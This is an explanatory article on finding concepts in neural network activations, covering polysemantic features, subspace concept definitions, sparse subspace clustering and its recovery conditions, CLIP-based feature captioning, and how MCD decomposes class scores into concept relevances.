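# Finding Concepts in Neural Network Activations: Subspace Clustering, Feature Captioning and Tests of Coherence

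## Concepts, directions and subspaces in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes on the results. An activation is the number that a unit inside the network produces for a given input. Training determines the arithmetic but doesn't label the activations, so an engineer who inspects a trained network finds thousands of unexplained numbers per input. Concept discovery is the part of interpretability research that tries to explain them. Researchers look for structures in the activations that correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a car's wheel or a day of the week, and test whether the network uses them. The practical motive is mostly auditing. A network can reach right answers by relying on an accidental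 pattern in its training data, and a list of the concepts behind its decisions might reveal that.

### From a photograph to a class score

ResNet-50 is a widely used image network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Its last convolutional layer turns a photograph into a grid, H cells high and W cells wide, with F numbers in each cell. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, H and W are both 7 and F is 2,048. The F numbers in one cell form a feature vector, and each coordinate of that vector is a feature. Each cell corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph, so researchers can later locate the part of a picture where a concept appears.

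Little happens after this layer. The network averages the 49 feature vectors into one vector φ. For each class it holds a weight vector *w* of the same length and a constant *b*, and it computes

score = *w* · φ + *b* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*_Fφ_F + *b*.

Suppose there are three features, with activations φ = (2, 1, 4), weights *w* = (3, 0, −0.5) and bias *b* = 0. The class's score is 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. The second feature is active but contributes nothing, and the third has the largest activation but lowers the score. So a strongly active feature doesn't necessarily raise the class's score.

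### Why single features are hard to read

One way to find out what a feature responds to is to run a large collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the network and look at the ones that give the highest values. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) scale every feature vector to length 1 and define a feature's highly activating images as those on which its value exceeds a threshold α. Sometimes this works very well. In one of their networks, the highly activating images for feature 10 all show the same breed of shaggy dog.

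Feature 188 of another network, a ResNet-50 trained without labels by a method called DINO, responds strongly to unrelated images, including mushrooms and water towers. A feature that responds strongly to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and no single word describes it. Kalibhat and colleagues report that individual features explain less than 20% of the space in the networks they studied. Only about a fifth of the features exceeded the threshold α on more than ten images, and for some of these, including feature 188, the images had no common property. The other four fifths had too few strong activations to qualify, which does not make them polysemantic. With a lower α, more of them would have qualified.

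The usual explanation for polysemantic features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network's activations are sums of many more directions than there are features, with only a few directions active for any one input. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates this hypothesis before revising it. Under superposition, directions have to share features. In an invented example with three features, a mushroom produces the activations (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a water tower produces (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first feature is 0.8 for both, so it does not distinguish them. The first and second features together pick out mushrooms, and the first and third pick out water towers.

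Kalibhat and colleagues found the same pattern in the DINO network. Feature 763 responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and feature 1927 responds to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activate both features show only morel textures. Images that strongly activate features 763 and 1007 show coral reefs. But adding a second condition always narrows the set of images, so a more coherent set does not by itself prove that the pair functions as a unit in the network.

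### Four definitions of a concept

Single features may be the wrong unit for concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) orders the candidate units by generality. A network with three features can be pictured as a room. One corner of the floor is the origin, the three edges that meet there represent the features, and every feature vector is an arrow from that corner into the room.

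1. A concept is a single feature. It must run along one of the three edges.
2. A concept is one of a set of orthogonal directions. Imagine three sticks fixed at right angles to one another, which can turn as a block but cannot bend. Each stick now mixes several features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such a set: it takes the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on.
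3. A concept is an arbitrary direction. The sticks come apart and may lean towards each other. Vielhaben and colleagues argue for this freedom on the ground that nothing in training keeps concepts perpendicular, and the parts of an animal, for example, are related.
4. A concept is a subspace of any dimension. A flat sheet of card passes through the corner at some angle, and every arrow that lies in the sheet belongs to the concept. Formally, the concept is the set of all weighted sums of *d* basis vectors, and *d* can differ from one concept to the next, so the same room can hold a sheet and a stick that pokes out of it.

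Each definition includes the ones above it as special cases, since a feature is one particular direction and a direction is a subspace with *d* = 1. All four are linear. Vielhaben and colleagues defend linear definitions for the last layer, where only averaging and a weighted sum follow. They allow that curved structures might be worth looking for in earlier layers, where non-linear steps follow.

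### What a subspace can hold that a direction cannot

One reason to represent concepts as subspaces is that a single concept can take many forms. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, tested this on ImageNet's basketball class with VGG16, an older image network. PCA produced separate concepts for shirts of different colours and none for the ball. Grouping the feature vectors into subspaces produced one concept for shirts and others for heads, the ball, and the floor and wall of the gym. PCA did better on golden retrievers, which look much more alike, though it still split the nose across two directions.

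This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers judged the concepts by looking at pictures, and PCA concepts differ from theirs in being both one-dimensional and orthogonal. When the researchers reduced each subspace to its dominant direction, they thought the result still had some value, so part of the gain may come from the grouping rather than the extra dimensions.

Language models offer a sharper example. They produce a feature vector for every token, a piece of text about the length of a word, and Engels and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the vectors for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. The circle needs two dimensions, because if Monday is at the top and only each day's height is recorded, Tuesday and Sunday get the same value. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional structure irreducible if no rotation and shift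 of the axes separates it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be if each had its own axis. In their numerical tests, the weekday circle looked harder to reduce than a typical cluster. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results support the view that these models use them for calendar arithmetic.

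Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B represent times such as Monday evening. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the weekday vectors by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far. Pushing the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. A subspace can therefore be real and useful even if most of the points in it have no meaning.

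Researchers also disagree about whether the plane is the elementary unit. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) accepts that such shapes exist but argues that one-dimensional pieces should be enough to rebuild them. It identifies twelve month-related directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. It also recovers geometric structure from directions of this kind. Seven separate weekday states would fit this account fairly well, though they do not establish it.

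### What the extra dimensions cost

In a ResNet-50, Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 subspace concepts per class to reach a completeness of 0.5, where completeness is the share of the class's weight vector that the concepts cover. With PCA they needed 146.7 single directions, which gives a reader about thirty times as many concepts to interpret. But the subspaces had 44.2 dimensions on average, so each one contains more to interpret, and about five of them together take up more than 200 dimensions, which is more than the PCA directions did.

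People usually interpret a concept by looking at its prototypes, the few examples that activate it most strongly. For a direction, the activation is how far a feature vector extends along a line. For a subspace, it is the length of the feature vector's projection onto the subspace, regardless of which way the projection points. Two images can therefore have equal activations even if their projections point in quite different directions within the 44 dimensions, and three prototypes cannot show all of that variety. The class score is a weighted sum, so for any given class it depends on only one direction within each subspace. The other 43 dimensions may help to group varied examples or matter for other classes, but they do not affect this class's score.

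Larger subspaces are harder to interpret. K-means, a simpler method that clusters vectors by their distance from a centre, reached the same completeness with only 2.7 concepts of 74.7 dimensions each, but Vielhaben and colleagues found the prototypes broad and difficult to distinguish. A single subspace that filled the whole space would be perfectly complete but explain nothing. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object that even the 44-dimensional concepts can be hard to understand, and that the 2023 work never measured whether people understood them.

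### Clustering and captioning

Researchers interpret activations in two main ways. One is to collect feature vectors from many images and group them, for instance by sparse subspace clustering. The groups come without names, so researchers then look at examples to work out what each one might represent. The other is to start with a feature, or a small set of features, that someone has already chosen, gather the inputs that activate it strongly, and describe what those inputs share. Kalibhat and colleagues automate this second approach in a method named FALCON.

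To caption automatically, a program needs some way to compare a picture with a phrase, and FALCON gets this from CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in the same space. During training, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes, the encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions, and the training procedure compares all N × N combinations, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the mismatches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million pairs. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

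cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The invented mushroom and water-tower vectors above both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is simply 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For each highly activating image, FALCON picks the five captions with the highest cosine similarity from a very large collection. CLIP is a different network from the one under study, though, and a resemblance in CLIP's space need not exist in the other network's.

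### Coherence and faithfulness

Both routes produce a set of examples and perhaps a phrase, which are easy to accept because they look convincing. Coherence is the degree to which a concept's examples share one recognisable property that distinguishes them from other concepts' examples. This definition follows *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which requires a concept's examples to resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts. The paper treats a concept's importance to the prediction separately. Faithfulness is the degree to which a concept or caption reflects what the network computes.

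Suppose a network classifies photographs of farm animals, and a discovery method returns a concept for the class "horse" whose examples all show a wooden fence. The concept is coherent, because anyone can see what the examples share. But it is unfaithful as an account of how the network recognises horses, because painting out the fences leaves the horse scores unchanged and the class's weight vector has no component along the concept. Now suppose the same network has a direction that tracks a certain proportion of green to brown, and deleting it ruins the network's accuracy on sheep. That concept is faithful, but its top examples are a billiard table, a salad and a tree-lined street, which have no object in common.

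A concept can also meet both criteria without being the one a person would have guessed. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for an image network's basketball class was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They inspected 50 of the training images, and 48 contained a jersey.

Attempts to improve coherence can reduce faithfulness. The method of Ghorbani and colleagues discards image segments that fit poorly with the rest of their cluster, and Grobrügge and colleagues criticize it for not tracking how much information is lost. Vielhaben and colleagues avoid pushing concepts towards human categories, because doing so could make a network look more interpretable than it is. They accept that readers without expertise may find the resulting concepts obscure at first.

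## How sparse subspace clustering groups activations

Subspace clustering sorts vectors by the low-dimensional subspace they lie in, when nobody knows in advance which vector belongs to which subspace. Computer vision researchers worked on it for problems such as separating the moving objects in a video. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, set out the algorithm that Vielhaben and colleagues later applied to activations in their multi-dimensional concept discovery. The algorithm first expresses every vector as a combination of a few others, then groups the vectors according to which ones appear in each other's combinations.

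### Where k-means goes wrong

Four activation vectors with two features each might be (1, 0), (10, 0), (1, 1) and (10, 10). The first two lie on a horizontal line through the origin, and the other two lie on a diagonal line through it. If an activation's direction represents what is in the image and its length represents only how strongly it is present, the four vectors represent two concepts, each with a weak and a strong example.

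K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres. Grouping the two short vectors together gives a centre of (1, 0.5) and an error of 0.5. The two long vectors have a centre of (10, 5) and an error of 50, for a total of 50.5. Grouping by line gives an error of 40.5 for the horizontal pair and 81 for the diagonal pair, for a total of 121.5. K-means therefore groups the vectors by length instead of by line.

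Scaling every vector to length 1 would make k-means work here, because the two vectors on each line would then coincide, but it doesn't help in general. With three features, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) lie in the same horizontal plane and are 1.2 apart, while (0.8, 0, 0.6), which lies in an upright plane, is only 0.85 from the first. Elhamifar and Vidal point out that the vectors in a subspace can be spread out in any way and need not gather around a centre.

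### Writing each vector in terms of the others

Sparse subspace clustering ignores distance and asks which vectors can be used to rebuild which. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are all the feature vectors. For each vector φᵢ, the algorithm finds a list of coefficients *r*ᵢ such that

φᵢ = Φ*r*ᵢ, with *r*ᵢᵢ = 0.

The condition *r*ᵢᵢ = 0 rules out the useless answer in which a vector is simply itself. This step is called self-representation.

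In the example, (1, 0) is 0.1 times (10, 0), and (10, 0) is 10 times (1, 0). The diagonal vectors contribute nothing to either, because any net contribution from them would have a vertical component that the horizontal vectors couldn't cancel. The diagonal vectors are likewise reconstructed from each other. Self-representation therefore links only vectors on the same line, whatever their lengths.

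Larger collections usually allow infinitely many ways to write one vector as a linear combination of the others, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. A vector in a *d*-dimensional subspace can be written using at most *d* others from that subspace, which suggests choosing the combination with the fewest non-zero coefficients. No efficient general method for finding that combination is known, so Elhamifar and Vidal minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, known as the ℓ1 norm. This minimisation is easy to compute and tends to leave most coefficients at zero.

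Adding a vertical line with the vectors (0, 1) and (0, 10) shows why the choice of norm matters. After all six vectors are scaled to length 1, each line holds two identical ones. A diagonal vector can be rebuilt from 1 times the other diagonal vector, or from 0.71 times a horizontal vector plus 0.71 times a vertical one. The absolute values of the coefficients (the ℓ1 norm) sum to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so minimising the ℓ1 norm selects only the other diagonal vector. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients (the squared ℓ2 norm) would instead spread the weight over all five other vectors, with 0.33 on the diagonal one and 0.24 on each of the rest, which would connect the three lines.

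Without the scaling, rebuilding (10, 10) from (1, 1) takes a coefficient of 10, while rebuilding it from (10, 0) and (0, 10) takes coefficients that sum to only 2, so the ℓ1 solution would use vectors from the wrong lines. Scaling a vector doesn't change which subspace it lies in, and Elhamifar and Vidal recommend it for this kind of imbalance.

### From coefficients to groups

The lists *r*ᵢ form the columns of a matrix R. It need not be symmetric, as the documentation page sparse-plex's *Sparse Subspace Clustering (SSC)* explains, since one vector can help to rebuild another without the reverse being true. The algorithm therefore adds the two directions together:

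W = |R| + |Rᵀ|.

W is called the affinity matrix. It describes a network in which each feature vector is a node and each entry of W is the strength of the link between two nodes. In the four-vector example, the link between (1, 0) and (10, 0) has strength 0.1 + 10 = 10.1. Elhamifar and Vidal suggest first dividing each column of R by its largest absolute entry, so that a few large coefficients do not dominate. Both links in the example then have strength 2.

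Spectral clustering divides this network into groups. It starts from the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's total link strength. For the four vectors this gives

| | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
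| (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per node, that multiplying by L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The network has as many separate pieces as L has eigenvalues equal to zero. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two pieces. To assign the nodes to groups, the algorithm takes the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, one for each group wanted, and uses their entries as new coordinates for the nodes. After rescaling, both horizontal vectors have the coordinates (1, 0) and both diagonal vectors have (0, 1). Finally, the algorithm runs k-means, which now works because closeness in these coordinates reflects links between nodes.

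Real data contain false links. Suppose the coefficients also join (1, 0) to (1, 1) with a strength of 0.2. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. Only one is exactly zero because the new link connects the whole network, but the largest jump, called the spectral gap, is still between the second and third eigenvalues. Counting the eigenvalues below the gap gives an estimate of the number of clusters. Many false links make the gap harder to identify. Elhamifar and Vidal say the estimate is often unreliable on noisy data, and in their comparisons they gave every algorithm the correct number of clusters.

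### Conditions for recovery

The mathematical guarantees concern the coefficients. A solution is subspace-preserving if each vector has non-zero coefficients only for vectors from its own subspace. Whether the ℓ1 solution has this property depends on how the subspaces are arranged.

Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. The horizontal and diagonal lines are independent, since 1 + 1 = 2. Disjointness is a weaker condition, which requires only that each pair of subspaces meets only at the origin. Three lines in a plane are disjoint but not independent, because their dimensions add up to 3 and the plane has only 2.

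For independent subspaces and noise-free data, Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the ℓ1 solution is subspace-preserving, provided that the vectors in each subspace span it. If a solution used vectors from other subspaces, their contributions would have to sum to zero, so dropping them would reduce the ℓ1 norm. The result doesn't depend on the angles between the subspaces or the spread of the vectors, and it also holds for the ℓ2 norm.

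With disjoint subspaces the other vectors can genuinely help, as the horizontal and vertical vectors did with the diagonal, so the solution has to be cheaper inside the right subspace than outside it. For vectors of length 1, Elhamifar and Vidal show that this holds for a *d*-dimensional subspace if

σ > √*d* · cos θ.

Here θ is the smallest angle between any vector in the subspace and any vector in another subspace. The number σ measures how well the data cover the subspace. It is the smallest singular value of the best set of *d* vectors from the subspace, and it is 1 if those vectors are perpendicular and close to 0 if they nearly fit into a smaller subspace. For lines, σ and *d* are both 1, so any angle above zero is enough. Four-dimensional subspaces need angles above 60 degrees even when the data are perfectly spread, and 44-dimensional subspaces need angles above about 81 degrees.

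The algorithm can still cluster vectors correctly when this condition fails. Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, prove that it can do so when the subspaces intersect.

The dimensions reported for activations show which case is likely to apply. Vielhaben and colleagues' concepts for a single class have an average total of about 212 dimensions, well below the layer's 2,048, so they could be independent. Ten classes with no shared concepts would need about 2,120 dimensions, more than the layer has, so the stronger guarantee could not cover a sample drawn from all ten.

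Subspace-preserving coefficients link only vectors from the same subspace, but they may not connect all of them. The vectors of one subspace can split into several unconnected groups, and one concept would then appear as two. Elhamifar and Vidal cite earlier theory showing that this can't happen in subspaces of two or three dimensions, but can in four or more if the data are distributed unusually. It never happened in their own experiments.

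### Noise, outliers and small angles

Measured vectors rarely lie exactly in a subspace. Elhamifar and Vidal allow for this by writing Φ = ΦR + E + Z, where E holds a few large errors and Z holds small noise everywhere, and by minimising the two error terms together with the coefficients R. They left the theory of the noisy case open. In *Robust subspace clustering* (2013), Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès proved that a related algorithm can recover subspaces from noisy data under mild requirements on the subspaces' orientation and the number of samples.

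When the angle between two subspaces is small, a vector can be rebuilt almost as well from vectors in the wrong subspace as from vectors in the right one. Elhamifar and Vidal tested this with three artificial four-dimensional subspaces in a 50-dimensional space, varying the smallest angle from 6 to 60 degrees. The errors disappeared when both the angle and the number of vectors were large enough. At small angles, adding more vectors made the final grouping worse because it also added false links.

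Their real data suggest that noise causes more errors than small angles between subspaces. In 155 videos with two or three moving objects, the subspaces were always less than 10 degrees apart, but the data were almost noise-free, and the algorithm misplaced only 2.18% of the tracked points on average. In photographs of faces under changing light, the subspaces were 10 to 20 degrees apart, but shadows and highlights added noise. The average error was 1.86% with two people and 10.94% with ten. When the researchers removed the shadows and highlights from each person's photographs separately, which requires knowing in advance which photographs show which person, the error with ten people fell to 0.89%.

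An outlier is a vector that belongs to none of the subspaces. Rebuilding it tends to take many unrelated vectors, so its coefficients have a large ℓ1 norm, and one can remove outliers by discarding every vector whose coefficients have a norm above a threshold. Soltanolkotabi and Candès prove that an extended version of the algorithm can succeed even when outliers far outnumber the other vectors.

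### Three ways to compute the coefficients

With *n* vectors, the original method solves *n* optimisation problems with about *n* unknowns each, which becomes slow for tens of thousands of vectors. Two later methods compute R differently but keep the affinity matrix and the spectral clustering.

*Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2015) builds each combination greedily. The algorithm picks the vector whose dot product with the target vector is largest in absolute value. It subtracts the part this vector accounts for, finds the best match to the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is small or it has used a set number of vectors. On features from 6,000 images of handwritten digits, this took about 13 minutes, compared with almost four hours for the ℓ1 method. It put more of its coefficient weight on the wrong digits (33% against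 16%), yet labelled more images correctly (91% against 86%). The paper's guarantees assume noise-free data, and when the subspaces are not independent, their conditions are harder to satisfy than those for the ℓ1 method.

Elastic net clustering mixes the two norms. You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, choose the coefficients *r* for a vector φ by minimising

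λ‖*r*‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖*r*‖₂² + (γ/2)‖φ − Φ*r*‖₂².

The last term allows an imperfect fit, and a larger γ penalises errors more heavily. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between few links and many. Suppose two identical vectors could each rebuild φ. Using one with a coefficient of 1 gives the same ℓ1 norm as using both with coefficients of 0.5, but the squared norm falls from 1 to 0.5 when both are used. The squared term therefore favours using both, which adds true links and helps keep the vectors in a subspace connected. If λ is too low, links to other subspaces also appear, as with the three lines.

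The algorithm is faster because, in the solution, a vector gets a non-zero coefficient only if its dot product with γ times the remaining misfit exceeds λ in absolute value. The algorithm solves the problem for a small set of vectors, applies this test to all the others, adds those that pass, drops those in the set that fail, and repeats until no new ones pass. Chong You and colleagues prove that this reaches the exact optimum in a finite number of steps. In their clustering experiments, they stopped after two rounds because further rounds did not improve the result.

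They compared the methods on four datasets, tuning each for its best accuracy. The table gives the share of items each method placed in the right group and the time it took. The ℓ1 column covers only one of their two ℓ1 programs, because the other ran out of memory on the larger datasets at 16 gigabytes.

| Dataset | ℓ1 | Orthogonal matching pursuit | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 photographs of objects | 53.75%, 16 min | 33.64%, 2 min | 69.24%, 3 min |
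| 11,554 photographs of faces | 39.05%, 67 min | 11.28%, 8 min | 52.98%, 13 min |
| 70,000 handwritten digits | 92.46%, 1,350 min | 46.84%, 24 min | 93.79%, 28 min |
| 581,012 records of forest cover | unfinished after 7 days | 48.76%, 783 min | 53.52%, 1,452 min |

The elastic net method was the most accurate throughout, though its inventors ran the comparison. Matching pursuit was 47% accurate on the full set of digits, which is hard to reconcile with its 91% accuracy on 6,000 of them in the 2015 paper, where the features were of the same kind. The sample sizes differ and the settings may too, so it is unclear how accurate matching pursuit is on large datasets.

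### Settings for network activations

Vielhaben and colleagues chose the elastic net for activations because it copes with both noise and large samples. They say that matching pursuit is not robust to noise and does not allow outliers to be removed with a threshold, and that the original method does not scale. At 49 feature vectors per image, 1,300 images of one class give 63,700 vectors, and a full coefficient matrix for them would have about four billion entries. The researchers therefore cluster a random sample of the vectors.

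They set γ to 10 in all experiments because this kept the computing time low. They report, without giving figures, that the results are not sensitive to γ between 5 and 50. For vectors of length 1, the test above means a vector gets links if its cosine similarity with at least one other vector exceeds λ/10 in absolute value. This threshold is never more than 0.1, so few activations are likely to fail the test. They give no value for λ when describing the settings, although it controls the trade-off between missing links and false ones.

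After the first fit, the method removes outliers by the ℓ1 norm of their coefficients, using an empirically chosen percentile threshold of 0.75, and fits the coefficients again for the remaining vectors. This threshold appears to exclude a quarter of the sample from defining the concepts. Grid cells that straddle two objects might be over-represented among the excluded vectors, since representing their activations requires vectors from both objects.

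Several choices remain with the user:

- The layer. Clustering works at any layer, although linear subspaces are easiest to justify at the last one.
- The images. A sample from one class gives concepts specific to that class, and a sample from the whole training set gives concepts that classes can share.
- The number of clusters. The method allows either the spectral gap or a preset number.

Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts in their experiments without relying on the spectral gap. They used five throughout in 2022, and in their main comparison a year later they used as many as each class needed to reach a completeness of 0.5. The number of concepts in these results therefore reflects a decision about how much to explain and is not evidence that the activations fall into that many natural groups.

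### Do activations lie near a union of subspaces?

All the guarantees assume that the data lie in or near a collection of low-dimensional subspaces. Elhamifar and Vidal had good reason to assume this for their own data. Under a standard camera model, the tracked points on one rigid object lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions, and photographs of a matt face under varying light lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace. They also checked the singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each direction. These fell almost to zero after the fourth for moving objects and levelled off around the ninth for faces.

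No comparable law applies to the activations of a trained network. Vielhaben and colleagues adopt the assumption without testing it and write that the members of a cluster lie in a linear subspace by construction. That is true only if the assumption holds, because the algorithm divides any set of vectors into as many groups as the user requests.

Superposition, if it is right, only partly supports the assumption. If each activation is a sum of a few active directions, then all activations with the same active directions lie in one subspace. But the number of subspaces grows very quickly with the number of directions. Ten directions with three active at a time already give 120 subspaces, and many of these share directions, so they are neither independent nor disjoint. A grid cell that shows part of a shirt against a gym floor would belong partly to two concepts, but the clustering has to assign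 it to one.

A linear subspace always passes through the origin, but a group of activations may lie on a plane that does not. Elhamifar and Vidal give the example of two parallel lines on opposite sides of the origin. Both lines span the same plane through the origin, so a method that looks for linear subspaces can't distinguish them. Requiring each vector's coefficients to add up to 1 solves this, but the self-representation that Vielhaben and colleagues describe does not include that requirement.

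The comparison with k-means offers some indirect evidence on whether subspace clustering finds flatter groups. Each k-means concept had more dimensions, but this may be because k-means used fewer, larger clusters, which naturally take up more dimensions. The totals per class are close, at about 202 dimensions for k-means and 212 for subspace clustering.

The handwritten digits are the closest thing to activations with known correct groups, because You and colleagues clustered the outputs of a convolutional network with fixed filters rather than the raw pixels. Even the ℓ1 method put 16% of its coefficient weight on the wrong digits, so the subspaces were approximate at best, but the groups were still mostly right. A direct test on a trained network would fit a subspace to each cluster, measure how much of some held-out feature vectors it captures, and compare the result with that for artificial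 vectors that have the same overall variances and correlations but no built-in subspaces. Clustering a second random sample would show whether the same subspaces come back.

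## From clusters to concept maps and relevance scores

Clustering produces groups of feature vectors from a sample of images. To explain a decision about a new photograph, a researcher also needs to know where each concept appears in it and how much each concept adds to the class's score. Vielhaben and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2022 as part of SSCCD (sparse subspace clustering for concept discovery). A year later, in MCD (multi-dimensional concept discovery), they kept the clustering but changed how they compare new vectors with the concepts.

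### A basis for each cluster

A new feature vector doesn't belong to any cluster, so both methods replace each cluster with the subspace that its members roughly fill. They run PCA on the members and keep the *d* directions along which the members vary most as basis vectors. They set *d* with a rule that Fukunaga and Olsen published in 1971, which in its usual form counts the directions whose variance exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest variance. If the variances are 50, 20, 4, 0.3 and 0.1 and the fraction is 5%, the cut-off is 2.5 and the concept gets three dimensions. The dimension of a concept therefore depends partly on the fraction used.

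Standard PCA also subtracts the cluster's average vector first, which can matter because a linear subspace must pass through the origin. In a cluster of the vectors (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), all the variation is vertical, so standard PCA returns (0, 1) as the main direction and misses the horizontal one, which accounts for nearly all of each vector's length. Without the subtraction, the main direction is (1, 0). Vielhaben and colleagues describe the step only as PCA, so they could have used either version.

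### Concept maps from angles

SSCCD compares a feature vector φ with a concept by the angle θ between them. If *p* is the point of the subspace nearest to φ, then

cos θ = |*p*| / |φ|.

For example, if the concept's subspace is the floor of a room and φ = (3, 0, 4), where the last number is the height, then *p* = (3, 0, 0), the cosine is 3/5 and the angle is about 53 degrees. The method repeats this for every cell of the grid, enlarges the grid of angles to the photograph's size by blending neighbouring values, and lays it over the picture. Small angles mark where the concept appears.

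To turn the map into a definite region, SSCCD uses as its threshold the median angle between the concept and the members of its own cluster. The user doesn't have to choose the threshold, but half of the vectors that defined the concept don't count as examples of it.

SSCCD takes its relevance scores from attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Vielhaben and colleagues mainly used Integrated Gradients and added up its values for all the pixels inside a concept's region. They got nearly the same ranking of concepts with a method that replaces the region with other content and measures the change in the prediction, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.9 across 42 ImageNet classes.

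For the police van class, the five concepts in VGG16 had these average relevances: livery 8.0, windows 7.8, tyres and underbody 3.7, street 0.5 and buildings 0.3. In a ResNet-50, they were livery and windows 5.4, emergency lights 3.1, tyres and underbody 1.2, street 0.3 and background 0.02. The researchers took the lack of an emergency lights concept in VGG16 as a hint that it used a different strategy. But when they used more than five clusters, VGG16 had an emergency lights concept too, so the apparent difference between the networks may only reflect the choice of five concepts. The spectral gap would have suggested only two concepts for this class.

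Another experiment used a network trained on portraits of celebrities. The researchers found concepts in the photographs labeled "male" and applied them to those labeled "female". For the nose concept, the smallest angle in a photograph averaged 0.99 times the threshold for men and 1.05 times for women. The researchers concluded that the network has separate concepts for male and female noses. The averages fall on either side of the threshold, but they are only 6% apart, so the angles for many photographs of men and women may well overlap.

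A more basic limitation of SSCCD's relevance scores is that they depend only on which pixels a concept covers. Two concepts that cover the same region therefore get the same score, even if the network uses only one of them.

### Dividing a feature vector among the concepts

MCD avoids this by dividing the feature vector itself. The concepts rarely fill the whole feature space, so the method adds their orthogonal complement, which contains every direction at right angles to all of them. With 2,048 features and concepts that take up 212 dimensions, the complement has the remaining 1,836. Vielhaben and colleagues then write each feature vector as a sum with one part in each concept and one in the complement:

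φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φⁿ + φ^⊥.

Suppose there are three features and two concepts, the lines through (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vector φ = (3, 1, 2) splits into (3, 0, 0) for the first concept, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 2) for the complement.

The length of φˡ, the part that belongs to concept *l*, is the concept's activation in that cell. To produce a concept activation map, MCD divides all the lengths in an image by the length of the image's longest feature vector and enlarges the grid as before. To find a concept's prototypes, it ranks test images by the concept's highest activation in any cell.

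Using length instead of angle can change which images rank highest. For a concept along (1, 0), the vector (10, 10) has an activation of 10 before the division and an angle of 45 degrees, while the vector (1, 0) has an activation of 1 and an angle of zero. MCD would rank (10, 10) higher, and SSCCD would rank (1, 0) higher.

### The class score as a sum of relevances

In the last layer, the class's score is *w* · φ + *b*, where φ is now the average over all the cells. Replacing φ with its parts gives

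*w* · φ = *w* · φ¹ + … + *w* · φⁿ + *w* · φ^⊥ = *r*¹ + … + *r*ⁿ + *r*^⊥.

The relevance of concept *l* in this image is *r*ˡ = φˡ · *w*. If *w* = (2, −1, 1) in the three-feature example, the relevances are 6, −1 and 2, and they sum to 7, which is *w* · φ. The sum excludes the constant *b*. Vielhaben and colleagues call the equality between the summed relevances and *w* · φ a completeness relation, and it requires neither an attribution method nor retraining.

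Applying the same formula to each cell before averaging gives a relevance heatmap whose mean is *r*ˡ. A concept can be strongly active in a cell but have no relevance there if its part of the vector is perpendicular to *w*, so the heatmap can differ from the activation map. On the test images, a concept's activation and the positive part of its relevance had an average correlation of 0.45.

In one photograph of a police van, MCD found concepts for windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. The network was ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure. The two livery concepts contributed most of the score. The building also raised it, and an auditor would want to investigate this kind of dependence on background. Only the complement, which mainly covered the background, had negative relevance.

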